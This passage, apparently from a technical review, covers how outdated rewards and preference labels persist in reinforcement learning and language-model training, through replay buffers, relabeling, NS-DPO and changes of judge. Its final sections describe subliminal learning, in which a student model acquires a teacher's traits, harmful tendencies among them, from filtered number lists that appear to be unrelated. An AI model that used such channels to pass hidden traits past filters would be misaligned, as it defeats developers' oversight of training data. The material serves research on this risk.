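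Relabeling updates every stored score to match the current reward model, but the scores are only as accurate as that model is for the behaviour being scored. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that PEBBLE's queries to the teacher often covered behaviour the current policy no longer produced, so the answers improved the reward model in states the agent rarely visited. Hu and colleagues instead chose the clips shown to the teacher from recent experience and made recent steps a larger part of each training batch, which improved learning from the same number of labels. Performance declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer.

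"Relabeling" can also mean rescoring stored steps as if a different weighting of goals had applied, a method used to train some agents to serve many possible weightings. It doesn't involve revising the objective. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this method severely hurt performance, lowering it by about four standard deviations on one simulated running task, while changes to the buffer's size or structure did no harm. The result is a reason for caution about rescoring data for goals other than the current one, but it isn't evidence against bringing old scores up to date.

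### Reward weights that change during training

Keddouri and colleagues report a much more dramatic failure with a buffer that nobody relabeled. An operator writes an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage", and a small language model turns it into five weights between 0 and 5. Each weight applies to one feature of the situation, such as how close the agents are to their targets or how spread out they are. The weighted sum of the features is called the potential, $\Phi(s)$, and the agents receive an extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

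$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$, set at 0.99, discounts later rewards slightly. If the weights stay fixed, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once in the discounted total, so it cancels. The remaining terms don't depend on the agents' choices, so the extra reward can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

The researchers trained teams of three agents on three games. Each condition used five random seeds and ran for 100,000 episodes (complete plays). In Simple Spread, each agent must cover a different landmark. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must lift food together, which teams without the extra reward almost never discover. In the StarCraft game, three marines fight three others. The table gives the average success rate, or the win rate for StarCraft.

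| Condition | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 74.4% | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Weights fixed within long phases | 84.1% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The collapse in Simple Spread occurred with every seed, with success between 11.7% and 18.0%. In foraging, even constantly changing weights were far better than none. In StarCraft, changing weights lowered the average slightly and made results less consistent. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that changing weights can ruin a team that would be fairly competent without the extra reward, but help one that would otherwise learn nothing. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they have only one game of each kind and the games differ in many other ways.

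The researchers name four causes that act at the same time. The potentials stop cancelling when the weights change. The 5,000-episode buffer supplies rewards computed with old weights. The reward moves faster than the value network can follow. The network's training targets may include rewards that have changed by the time it learns from them. None of the four conditions relabels the buffer, and they left tests of different buffer sizes to later work. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the 59-point drop came from stale rewards.

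Some results suggest that stale rewards alone would not have caused the drop in success. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers replaced the network that combines the agents' value estimates with a simple sum and changed nothing else. The buffer still contained the same kind of stale rewards, but using new weights every episode lowered success in Simple Spread only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between seeds.

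The smoothed condition supports the same conclusion. Each episode's weights combine 20% of the language model's new answer with 80% of the previous weights, so a changed instruction takes almost full effect within 20 episodes. The buffer still mixes rewards from the old and new instructions for thousands of episodes after that, yet this condition did best in all three games. Smoothing mostly removes variation from one episode to the next. If the language model's answers vary independently around some average, smoothing cuts the variance of the weights to a ninth. It doesn't work reliably, though. In single runs, success ended at 86% with a 20% share for the new answer, but at 42% with a 10% share and 57.5% with a 30% share.

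Averaging alone should not cause a collapse here either. If every step in the buffer had the same mix of old and new weights, the average extra reward would have the same form as $F$, with averaged weights, and would not change the best policy. The extra reward could do harm only if the mix were uneven or learning were unstable, and it was only about 5% as large as the main reward.

In a further test, the researchers took a trained Simple Spread team that succeeded 80% of the time, set the weights to match a new instruction, and trained for 5,000 more episodes with those weights held constant. Success fell to 0% for two instructions and 0.5% for a third. One possible cause is that the value network had to relearn its values. Adding a fixed potential lowers the correct value of every action in a state by $\Phi(s)$, so new weights change the correct values even though the best actions stay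 the same. A developer who relabeled the whole buffer could still face this problem.

The success rate measures a task that never changed, so its collapse shows that learning was damaged, not that the team was still following an earlier instruction. Evidence of a blend of old and new instructions would be, for example, a team that still kept its distance after the operator had stopped asking it to avoid collisions.

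### When wrong rewards do little harm

Other experiments show agents learning well from entirely wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed dataset. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated robot tasks. On a task in which a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

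This happens because algorithms for fixed datasets are usually pessimistic and the datasets tend to be biased towards good behaviour. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to actions whose consequences aren't in the data. One such algorithm, which Li and colleagues use on a small grid, subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the data. As an example of the bias, recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so the longest recordings usually come from the policies that hop best. A pessimistic agent avoids actions after which the recordings end, and so learns to stay upright even when every reward is zero.

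Li and colleagues prove that this works whenever all policies that stay within the data are close to the best one, or when the wrong reward ranks them in nearly the right order. Their experiments also cover cases where neither condition holds. Wrong rewards generally hurt performance on datasets that mixed several policies, because such data contain many ways to stay upright, some much better than others. In another task, all recordings had the same length, so length carried no information about quality, and in most cases agents trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the policy that had produced the data.

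A replay buffer filled during training contains the behaviour of many successive policies. This makes it resemble the mixed datasets, so the harmless cases are a poor guide to it. Those cases also don't conflict with PEBBLE's relabeling results, because PEBBLE's agents choose their own actions and don't use this kind of pessimism.

Pessimism can also preserve behaviour that an old objective rewarded. Li and colleagues warn that when the data are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even correct rewards won't produce it. A dataset of answers selected by version 1 of a reward model may have this bias. If nearly all the stored answers open with praise, a pessimistic learner will keep opening with praise even after version 2 has rescored every answer, because the data contain few answers without it.

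### Effects that outlast corrected labels

Even if a developer relabels all the stored experience, the network has already spent part of its training on the old labels. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether that earlier training has a lasting effect. They used an image classifier, which let them change the labels without also changing what an agent explores. The network learned to sort photographs into ten classes over 2,500 epochs. In one version, every training label was wrong at first, and a fixed number became correct after each epoch until all were correct at epoch 1,000. The remaining 1,500 epochs used only correct labels.

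By the end, accuracy on the training images was almost the same as in a normal run. Accuracy on new images was significantly lower and had levelled off, so further training on correct labels was not closing the gap. The same happened when the wrong labels changed randomly every epoch, and when all labels were correct but the network saw only a small part of the data at first.

Igl and colleagues explain this by legacy features, patterns that the network learned to detect early and kept using because they were already there. To test the idea, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of wrong labels or missing images, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct data. After the first stage, they retrained only the last layer to measure how useful the network's features were for the real task. Features that supported about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, presumably because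 the network replaced them, but features that supported about 60% markedly lowered final accuracy.

If reward revisions behave the same way, a small revision could leave more of the old training's effects in place than a complete reversal would, because features learned under the old version would remain useful under the new one. But the wrong labels in these experiments were random, so they contained no consistent old objective for the network to retain. The lasting effect was worse performance on new images. The experiments show that correcting every label doesn't always produce the same network as training on correct labels from the start, but they don't show that the network keeps a preference from the old labels.

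The damage was reversible. A new network trained only to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images was as accurate on new images as a normally trained network. Igl and colleagues turned this into a method for training agents, which periodically trains a fresh network to copy the current policy, and it improved performance on unfamiliar game levels. The method relies on the old network giving good answers on the training data. If an old preference still affects those answers, the fresh network will learn it too.

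Early experience can also hinder later learning when the reward has been correct throughout. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents training repeatedly on a growing store of experience tend to overfit to its earliest part and then fail to learn from later evidence. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved results on both Atari games and simulated robots. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since shifted their attention from early overfitting to causes they can measure directly, such as network units that stop responding ("dead" units) or weights that grow too large. Igl and colleagues had evidence that dead units were not the main cause in their own case, because networks first trained on almost useless labels recovered well.

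These explanations have different consequences when the objective is revised. If a network has lost its ability to learn, it would keep old preferences because it changes slowly, and a reset would help. A network that instead reuses old features can learn the new labels perfectly and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, which a developer who tested only on training prompts would miss.

### Replay for language models

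Language-model developers usually train on each batch of responses once and then discard it, but replay becomes attractive when a response involves several web searches or a long game. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep complete attempts at a task in a replay buffer. The software samples attempts with larger rewards or penalties more often, but discounts them by age:

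$$p_i = \big(|r_i| + \epsilon\big)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta_i}{\tau}\right)$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every attempt available, and $\Delta_i$ is the number of training steps since the software collected the attempt. When $\tau$ has its usual value of 500, the priority halves about every 350 steps.

The discount is meant to account for outdated policies rather than outdated scores. When the current policy has moved away from the one that generated the stored responses, importance weighting gives a few samples large weights and most samples almost none. Ma and colleagues show that $n$ stored samples are then equivalent to at most $n\exp(-D_{\mathrm{KL}})$ fresh ones, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved. They assume that this distance grows steadily with each training step, which gives the exponential discount.

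The discount made a large difference. The table shows the best result each method reached during training on four of the tasks.

| Task | No replay | Replay without age discount | Replay with age discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by web search | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Box-pushing puzzle (score from −1 to 3) | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
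| Crossing a frozen lake from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

On the box-pushing puzzle, the result depended heavily on how fast the priority fell. The best score was 2.30 with $\tau$ at 500 and 1.50 with $\tau$ at 1,000. At 1,500, training failed as badly as it did with no discount. On a text version of the frozen-lake task, 1,000 worked best. Replay added little on a navigation task, which the model soon solved without it, or on school mathematics problems, which the model could mostly solve from the start.

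Stale judgments caused none of the harm from undiscounted replay in these experiments, because scoring an old attempt again would give the same number. The search task compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, the competition problems have whole-number answers, and the games score attempts by their own rules.

If developers revised a learned reward, the same formula would reduce the influence of old scores, but only as a side effect. It counts training steps, not revisions, so a score from just before a revision would keep nearly all its weight. Sampling by the size of the reward could also favour stale judgments. For example, version 1 scored the laptop answer that opens with praise at 2.0, and version 2 scored it at 0.3. With the researchers' settings, a stored copy with the old score would at first come up about three times as often as an equally old copy with the new score.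 It would come up more often than a fresh copy with the new score until it was about 950 steps old. Each time the copy with the old score came up, the policy would learn from a reward of 2.0, unless the software had rescored the answer first.

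## Experiments with reused preference data

Two experiments with language models seem to support opposite conclusions about reusing old preference labels. Wolf and colleagues trained a model through four rounds and got the best results by keeping all the labels from every round. Son and colleagues found that old labels could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and they designed a loss function that gives those labels less weight. The two teams changed different things. Wolf and colleagues used the same judge in all four rounds, while each round's policy generated new responses. Son and colleagues took their responses from existing datasets and switched to a different judge partway through.

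### Four rounds with one judge

Wolf and colleagues trained a small policy, with 410 million parameters. Their reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a follow-up, and the gold reward model that stood in for human judges had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained every new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, then trained the policy on that model's scores for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. They measured success by the gold model's scores on 2,000 other instructions. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, which had four.

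They compared the options for three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | Newest round only; an equal draw from every round; all rounds |
| Reward for training the policy | Newest reward model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Starting weights of the policy | SFT model; latest policy; interpolation between the last round's start and its result |

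To compare the options for labels, the researchers restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round and used only the newest reward model. Keeping all the labels worked best from the second round on. The advantage was clearest when the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score became negative, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive with all three options.

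By round four, the full pool held four times as many labels as the newest round alone, so its success could have come from quantity. The equal draw controls for quantity. It was the same size as one round's data and three-quarters of it was old, but it did slightly better than the newest labels alone. Old labels were therefore at least as useful as new ones, and most of the gain from pooling probably came from having more labels.

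Reusing old reward models helped less. With 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models was not clearly better than using the newest one alone. One likely reason is that the round-one model had not been trained on the kind of response that the round-four policy wrote. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the models' scores worked nearly as well as pooling the labels by round four. All these reward models were trained on labels from the same gold model. If the gold model had changed after round two, the mean in round four would have given half its weight to the old objective, and the minimum would have given a low score to any response that an old reward model scored low.

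Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse than those that restarted from the SFT model, although both used reward models trained on equal samples of old and new labels. The continued policies over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The restarted policies improved every round. Interpolated policies improved on average, but the runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

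This result is the closest in the experiment to residue. The labels were correct and the reward model was new, yet the policy's score still depended on its training under earlier reward models. The KL penalty is an unlikely cause. With the penalty set to 0.0001, moving 200 nats from the reference model lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, so the starting weights probably mattered far more than the reference model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, as the policy's responses became less varied. Such a policy gives a new reward model little to reinforce. But a low gold score could result either from the particular habits that the first reward model had overrated or from a general decline in the policy.

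### A judge that changes partway through

Son and colleagues start from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the score also depends on time. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a factor that shrinks with the label's age:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step at which the judge gave label $i$, $T$ is the current time step, and $h_i$ is the difference between the two implied rewards in the DPO loss. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a label's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

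They also prove a bound on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for present preferences. The bound grows with the square root of the total drift in preferences and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels. For a given amount of drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many under standard bounds for fixed preferences. The drift can be sudden or gradual, but the proof assumes that every time step has enough labels and that the policy's scores are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on the drift. The discount factor in the proof depends on this limit, so a developer would have to estimate the limit to use the result.

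A small simulation with 2,000 labels over 100 time steps showed how much the choice of $\gamma$ matters. The preferences shifted gradually from one set of features to another during the middle third. Accuracy on new pairs stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. Keeping only the last 33 steps, after the shift had ended, eventually worked about as well as discounting but took longer to train. Longer windows did worse because they included labels from before the shift ended.

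The main test used a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, assigned at random to 100 time steps. PairRM, a public reward model, labelled the pairs before a switch at step 51, 66 or 81. Another public reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the rest and the 500 test pairs. The researchers chose the pairs so that the two reward models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of them.

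The table follows from these settings and gives the share of labels that came from PairRM, the weight those labels keep when $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the share of all labels that ArmoRM would have reversed.

| Step of the switch | PairRM's share of labels | PairRM's share of weight in NS-DPO | Reversed labels if judges disagree on 70% of pairs | Reversed labels if judges disagree on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
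| 51 | 50% | 7% | 35% | 50% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% | 46% | 65% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% | 56% | 80% |

Ordinary DPO became less accurate as the judges disagreed more, and the gap between the methods widened when the switch came later. The largest gap was about 20 points. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition, probably because it gave ArmoRM's labels more total weight than PairRM's even when ArmoRM's made up only a fifth of the data. But the newest 14 steps carry just over half the total weight, so PairRM's labels would still have counted for more if the switch had come after step 87.

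Son and colleagues report that the two methods did about equally well when the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. When the switch came latest, 70% disagreement was enough to make most of the labels wrong by ArmoRM's standard. Whether most labels are wrong therefore doesn't explain exactly when ordinary DPO fails.

Similar gaps appeared with other kinds of change. In one dataset, the labels switched from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones. NS-DPO's advantage grew as the switch moved closer to the present, and it was more than 10 points when the change was gradual. For the sudden switches in this dataset, the researchers used the known date to set $\gamma$, which left labels from before the switch with roughly 1% or less of the newest label's weight. This nearly deletes the old labels, and a developer who didn't know the date couldn't set $\gamma$ this way.

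In another dataset, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy and ordinary DPO about 55%. The test questions were not in the training data, so the old labels also affected answers to new questions. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn that the right answer depends on the date, made no meaningful difference.

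The researchers simulated all this drift, and they measured agreement with labels rather than the quality of generated text. For each test pair, they checked whether the policy's implied reward was higher for the response the current judge preferred. Because implied rewards are relative to the reference model, this measure cannot detect preferences the reference model already had. Before DPO, Son and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the dataset's preferred responses, which by default include those the old judge preferred.

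Suppose this stage teaches the reference model to open with praise 88% of the time, and later training lowers that to 73%. The current judge prefers the plain answer and the implied reward is now higher for it, so the pair counts as correct, even though the policy still opens with praise in most responses.

Wrong labels affect generated text. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers reversed a known share of labels, trained a model on the altered data with DPO, and compared its responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. On a scale where 50 means the two were equally good, the model trained on altered data scored 45.9 with 10% of labels reversed and 34.5 with 30%. The reversals imitate annotation errors rather than the consistent preferences of an earlier judge.

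### When old labels are still correct

The two studies agree once the judge is taken into account. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, every old label was still correct in round four, so discarding any of them lost information. In Son and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, ArmoRM would have reversed at least half of PairRM's labels. The value of old labels therefore depends less on their age than on how often the current objective would reverse them.

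Son and colleagues also tested a dataset in which the judge never changed, and NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues, who found that fewer labels clearly hurt, because with $\gamma$ at 0.95, the 10,000 weighted labels contain only about as much statistical information as 3,850 equally weighted ones. But 3,850 labels may have been enough for a model with 7 billion parameters, while Wolf and colleagues gave their much smaller reward models between 1,000 and 4,000. Son and colleagues' test was also easier, since the model only had to rank stored pairs. A reward model in the four-round experiment had to give sensible scores while 6,000 steps of policy training turned up responses that it overrated.

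*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that let language models keep learning without losing what they know. These methods often train on old examples again, because the usual concern is that new training will erase old skills. The survey treats changing preferences as a special case in which a method must also reweight competing preferences. When the objective changes, the concern is instead that the model will retain too much of what it learned under the old one.

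Neither study combined a change of judge with repeated rounds. A direct test would follow the procedure of Wolf and colleagues for two rounds, replace the gold model, and run two more. If the new gold model disagreed with few of the old labels, pooling old and new labels could still be best, because the extra labels would improve the reward model wherever the two gold models agreed. Above some level of disagreement, keeping only the newest labels should work better. The experiments so far don't show what that level is, and it probably depends on how many new labels the developer can collect.

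### Changing the judge in ordinary datasets

The researchers chose pairs for the UltraFeedback experiments so that the judges disagreed on at least half of them. Ordinary revisions to a judge may reverse far fewer labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model would have reversed 25% of the human labels in one dataset of assistant conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries. If 80% of a dataset's labels came from an old judge and the new one reversed a quarter of those, a fifth of all labels would be wrong by the new judge's standard.

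When the old and new judges disagree on 25% of pairs, average accuracy is a poor measure of the old judge's remaining influence on a policy. A policy that followed the old judge on every pair would agree with the new one 75% of the time, which could look like ordinary imperfect training. To tell the difference, a researcher would need a disagreement set, meaning test pairs on which the two judges prefer different responses.

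Correcting the labels seems to improve the trained model. On both datasets in *RLTHF*, a DPO model trained on the corrected labels improved more over the SFT model than one trained on the original human labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* instead removed pairs whose labels disagreed with the reward model's rankings, which improved results on almost all benchmarks for both a Llama and a Qwen model. Neither result shows that the corrected or removed labels were outdated. UltraFeedback's labels came from scores that GPT-4 gave to individual responses. It often gave both responses in a pair the same score, and many labels were wrong or close to arbitrary from the start.

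*SimPO* (2024) compares the same two judges, PairRM and ArmoRM, but treats ArmoRM as the stronger reward model rather than as a sign that preferences had drifted. The researchers sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used PairRM to choose the best and worst as a pair. In an update, they used ArmoRM instead. They trained models on each set of pairs with nine methods and compared the models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 questions, adjusting for length.

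All nine methods did better with ArmoRM's choices, gaining between 1.0 and 11.2 points. DPO's win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. On another benchmark, which has difficult technical questions, DPO and SimPO each gained less than 3 points.

Several things besides the labels could explain part of the gain. Each judge chose its own best and worst responses, so the pairs themselves changed. The researchers also changed SimPO's settings for the update. GPT-4 Turbo did the evaluation, and its preferences may be closer to ArmoRM's. No model was trained on a mixture of the two sets, so the experiment shows what a developer could lose by keeping all the old judgments, but not the effect of keeping only a few.

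The comparison also shows that an earlier judge is not responsible for every fault. DPO lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 68.7% in the starting model to 49.8% with PairRM's pairs and 54.5% with ArmoRM's. The ArmoRM model started from the same checkpoint and never trained on PairRM's choices, so PairRM cannot have caused its drop in accuracy. If a developer had trained one model on PairRM's pairs and then on ArmoRM's, they could easily have blamed its poor mathematics on lingering effects of PairRM's choices.

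*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a cleaner comparison that found a much smaller effect. Its developers had several language models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, judge the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then trained a DPO model on each judge's labels. Labels from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama 3.1 model produced similar results, with GPT-4o slightly ahead on average. Reusing old labels after switching between these judges would therefore change little, at least in what benchmarks measure. The change from PairRM to ArmoRM was probably larger. An average over benchmarks could also miss a change in style, such as how often the model opens with praise.

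### Which behaviours preference labels can change

A preference label affects only the behaviours on which the two responses differ, even if the current judge would reverse it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on contested topics through SFT and then preference training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five responses to each at successive checkpoints. GPT-4o classified every response as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

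The researchers used SFT to train a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. The average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model instead became 15 points more supportive. The stances in the data explain much of the difference. In the samples the researchers classified, 72.3% of WildChat's answers were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

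The researchers then trained these models on UltraFeedback and on a dataset of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They describe the further change in stances as minimal, though in one case SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed more in length, tone or style. Old labels from such datasets are therefore more likely to have a lasting effect on a model's style than on its opinions. A stance acquired in SFT may also persist after the objective is revised, because the new labels contain few comparisons that could change it.

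To see what preference training can do when the labels address stances directly, Bhatia and colleagues generated two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. One version of the dataset labelled every supporting response as better, and another reversed all the labels. These changes followed on immigration in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

- **PPO** barely changed the model's stance with either set of labels. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, and stances moved further when they weakened it.
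- **DPO** raised the probability of support by 53 points when the labels favoured support, which the model already expressed fairly often. With the labels reversed, the model moved only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- **SimPO** raised support by 15 points when the labels favoured it. Its loss includes a target gap between the two responses, and once the model reaches this gap, further training has little effect.

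The DPO result suggests that a developer may not be able to undo a preference by training on the same number of reversed labels. This is consistent with the two-response theory, in which a policy's final probabilities depend on the reference model as well as on the labels. But the model learned its stance from SFT rather than from an earlier round of preference labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether support first learned through DPO would be equally hard to undo with reversed labels.

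The PPO result also depends on the penalty. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak one, and their policies moved hundreds of nats from the SFT model. Under those conditions, PPO can change a policy greatly, including in ways that later rounds fail to correct.

### How often people change their answers

Replacing a reward model changes many labels at once, but human preferences may change more slowly, or not in any consistent direction. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including their number of dependent children and the years of life they would gain. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

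On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when a comparison involved more trade-offs. These figures combine repeats within a session with repeats on different days, so some of the variation reflects inconsistency on a single day rather than a change of mind. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to look for changes in how people decided. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

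The instability made people harder to predict. The researchers grouped participants by how consistent their answers were and how similar their fitted models stayed between sessions. Neural networks trained on individual participants' choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people unstable on both measures than for the 147 stable on both. Predictions for the unstable group also became less accurate as more questions passed since training, and this trend was significant in three of four tests. A single language model trained on everyone's answers reduced the gap to 5 points but was less accurate for every group.

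These changes are much smaller than the simulated switches that Son and colleagues studied, and they probably affect pooled data differently. If some people start giving more weight to a patient's children while others give it less, the changes partly cancel, and the pooled labels become noisier without favouring an older standard. A shared change, such as one caused by new information or a new instruction to annotators, would not cancel. The study lasted at most two weeks and covered one kind of decision, made by people with no medical role, so it provides little evidence about how preferences for chatbot responses change over the months or years that a dataset may stay in use.

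Keswani and colleagues also question whether the newest answer is always the right target. The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better guides, or they may have become tired and started ignoring relevant information. NS-DPO would give their latest answers the most weight in either case. The researchers can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is correct, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

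## Experiments with training data written by older models

A developer can delete every old label and still train on text that an older model wrote. A model trained on that text without a filter learns whatever preferences the text displays. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, after a reward for a playful style had favoured such words in earlier models. A developer can keep only the old text that the current objective scores well, but experiments since 2025 show that a student model can still acquire an older model's tendencies from outputs that pass a filter. The size of the effect varies greatly between models, traits and training runs.

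### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect and named it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or a round of fine-tuning gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of random numbers.
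3. A filter discards every output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the original model without the trait, learns to imitate 10,000 of the remaining outputs.

The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in many wordings. A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the filter removed 23% to 38% of the outputs. Students still named the teacher's animal more often than the controls did. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning instead of numbers, and with harmful tendencies instead of a favourite animal.

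In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the number experiment with the original code and confirmed the main result. They also tested new traits. One student whose teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell a trait-carrying set of numbers from a control set, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

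The effect was uneven in the same study. Preferences for politicians passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. For three animals, training on numbers from a teacher that loved the animal made students like it less. The effect was larger in a Qwen model than in a Gemma model, and a Ministral model showed almost none. Traits can also pass through ordinary writing tasks, again unevenly. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students trained on a teacher's summaries almost always acquired a love of whales but never a love of giraffes.

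### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and suppose one small training step on the teacher's loss $L_T$ moves the teacher by $\Delta_T=-\eta\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output changes by about $J_x\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that also starts at $\theta_0$ and imitates these outputs, with squared error as its loss, then moves by

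$$\Delta_S\propto\sum_x J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S\propto\sum_x\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Because $\Delta_T$ points in a direction that lowers the teacher's loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices differ, and the product can have either sign.

Suppose the teacher had been trained on version 1 of a reward model, so that its loss was version 1's objective. The theorem then implies that a student with the same starting weights cannot get worse at that objective by taking a small step towards the teacher's outputs. But the theorem doesn't establish how much the student improves, and it assumes that the student imitates all the teacher's outputs. Filtering the outputs with version 2 breaks that assumption, because the student then imitates only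 a selection of them, which may move it away from version 1's objective.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. It used small Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have published several versions that differ in their initial random weights, the order of the pretraining data, or the data itself. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the typical increase in probability among those students.

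| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but the effect was usually small without one. One exception was a student that gained 61 points despite sharing neither initial weights nor data order with its teacher. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its general language ability declined.

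Abilities seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same Qwen model improved at counting letters after training on those answers, but stayed far below the teacher. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

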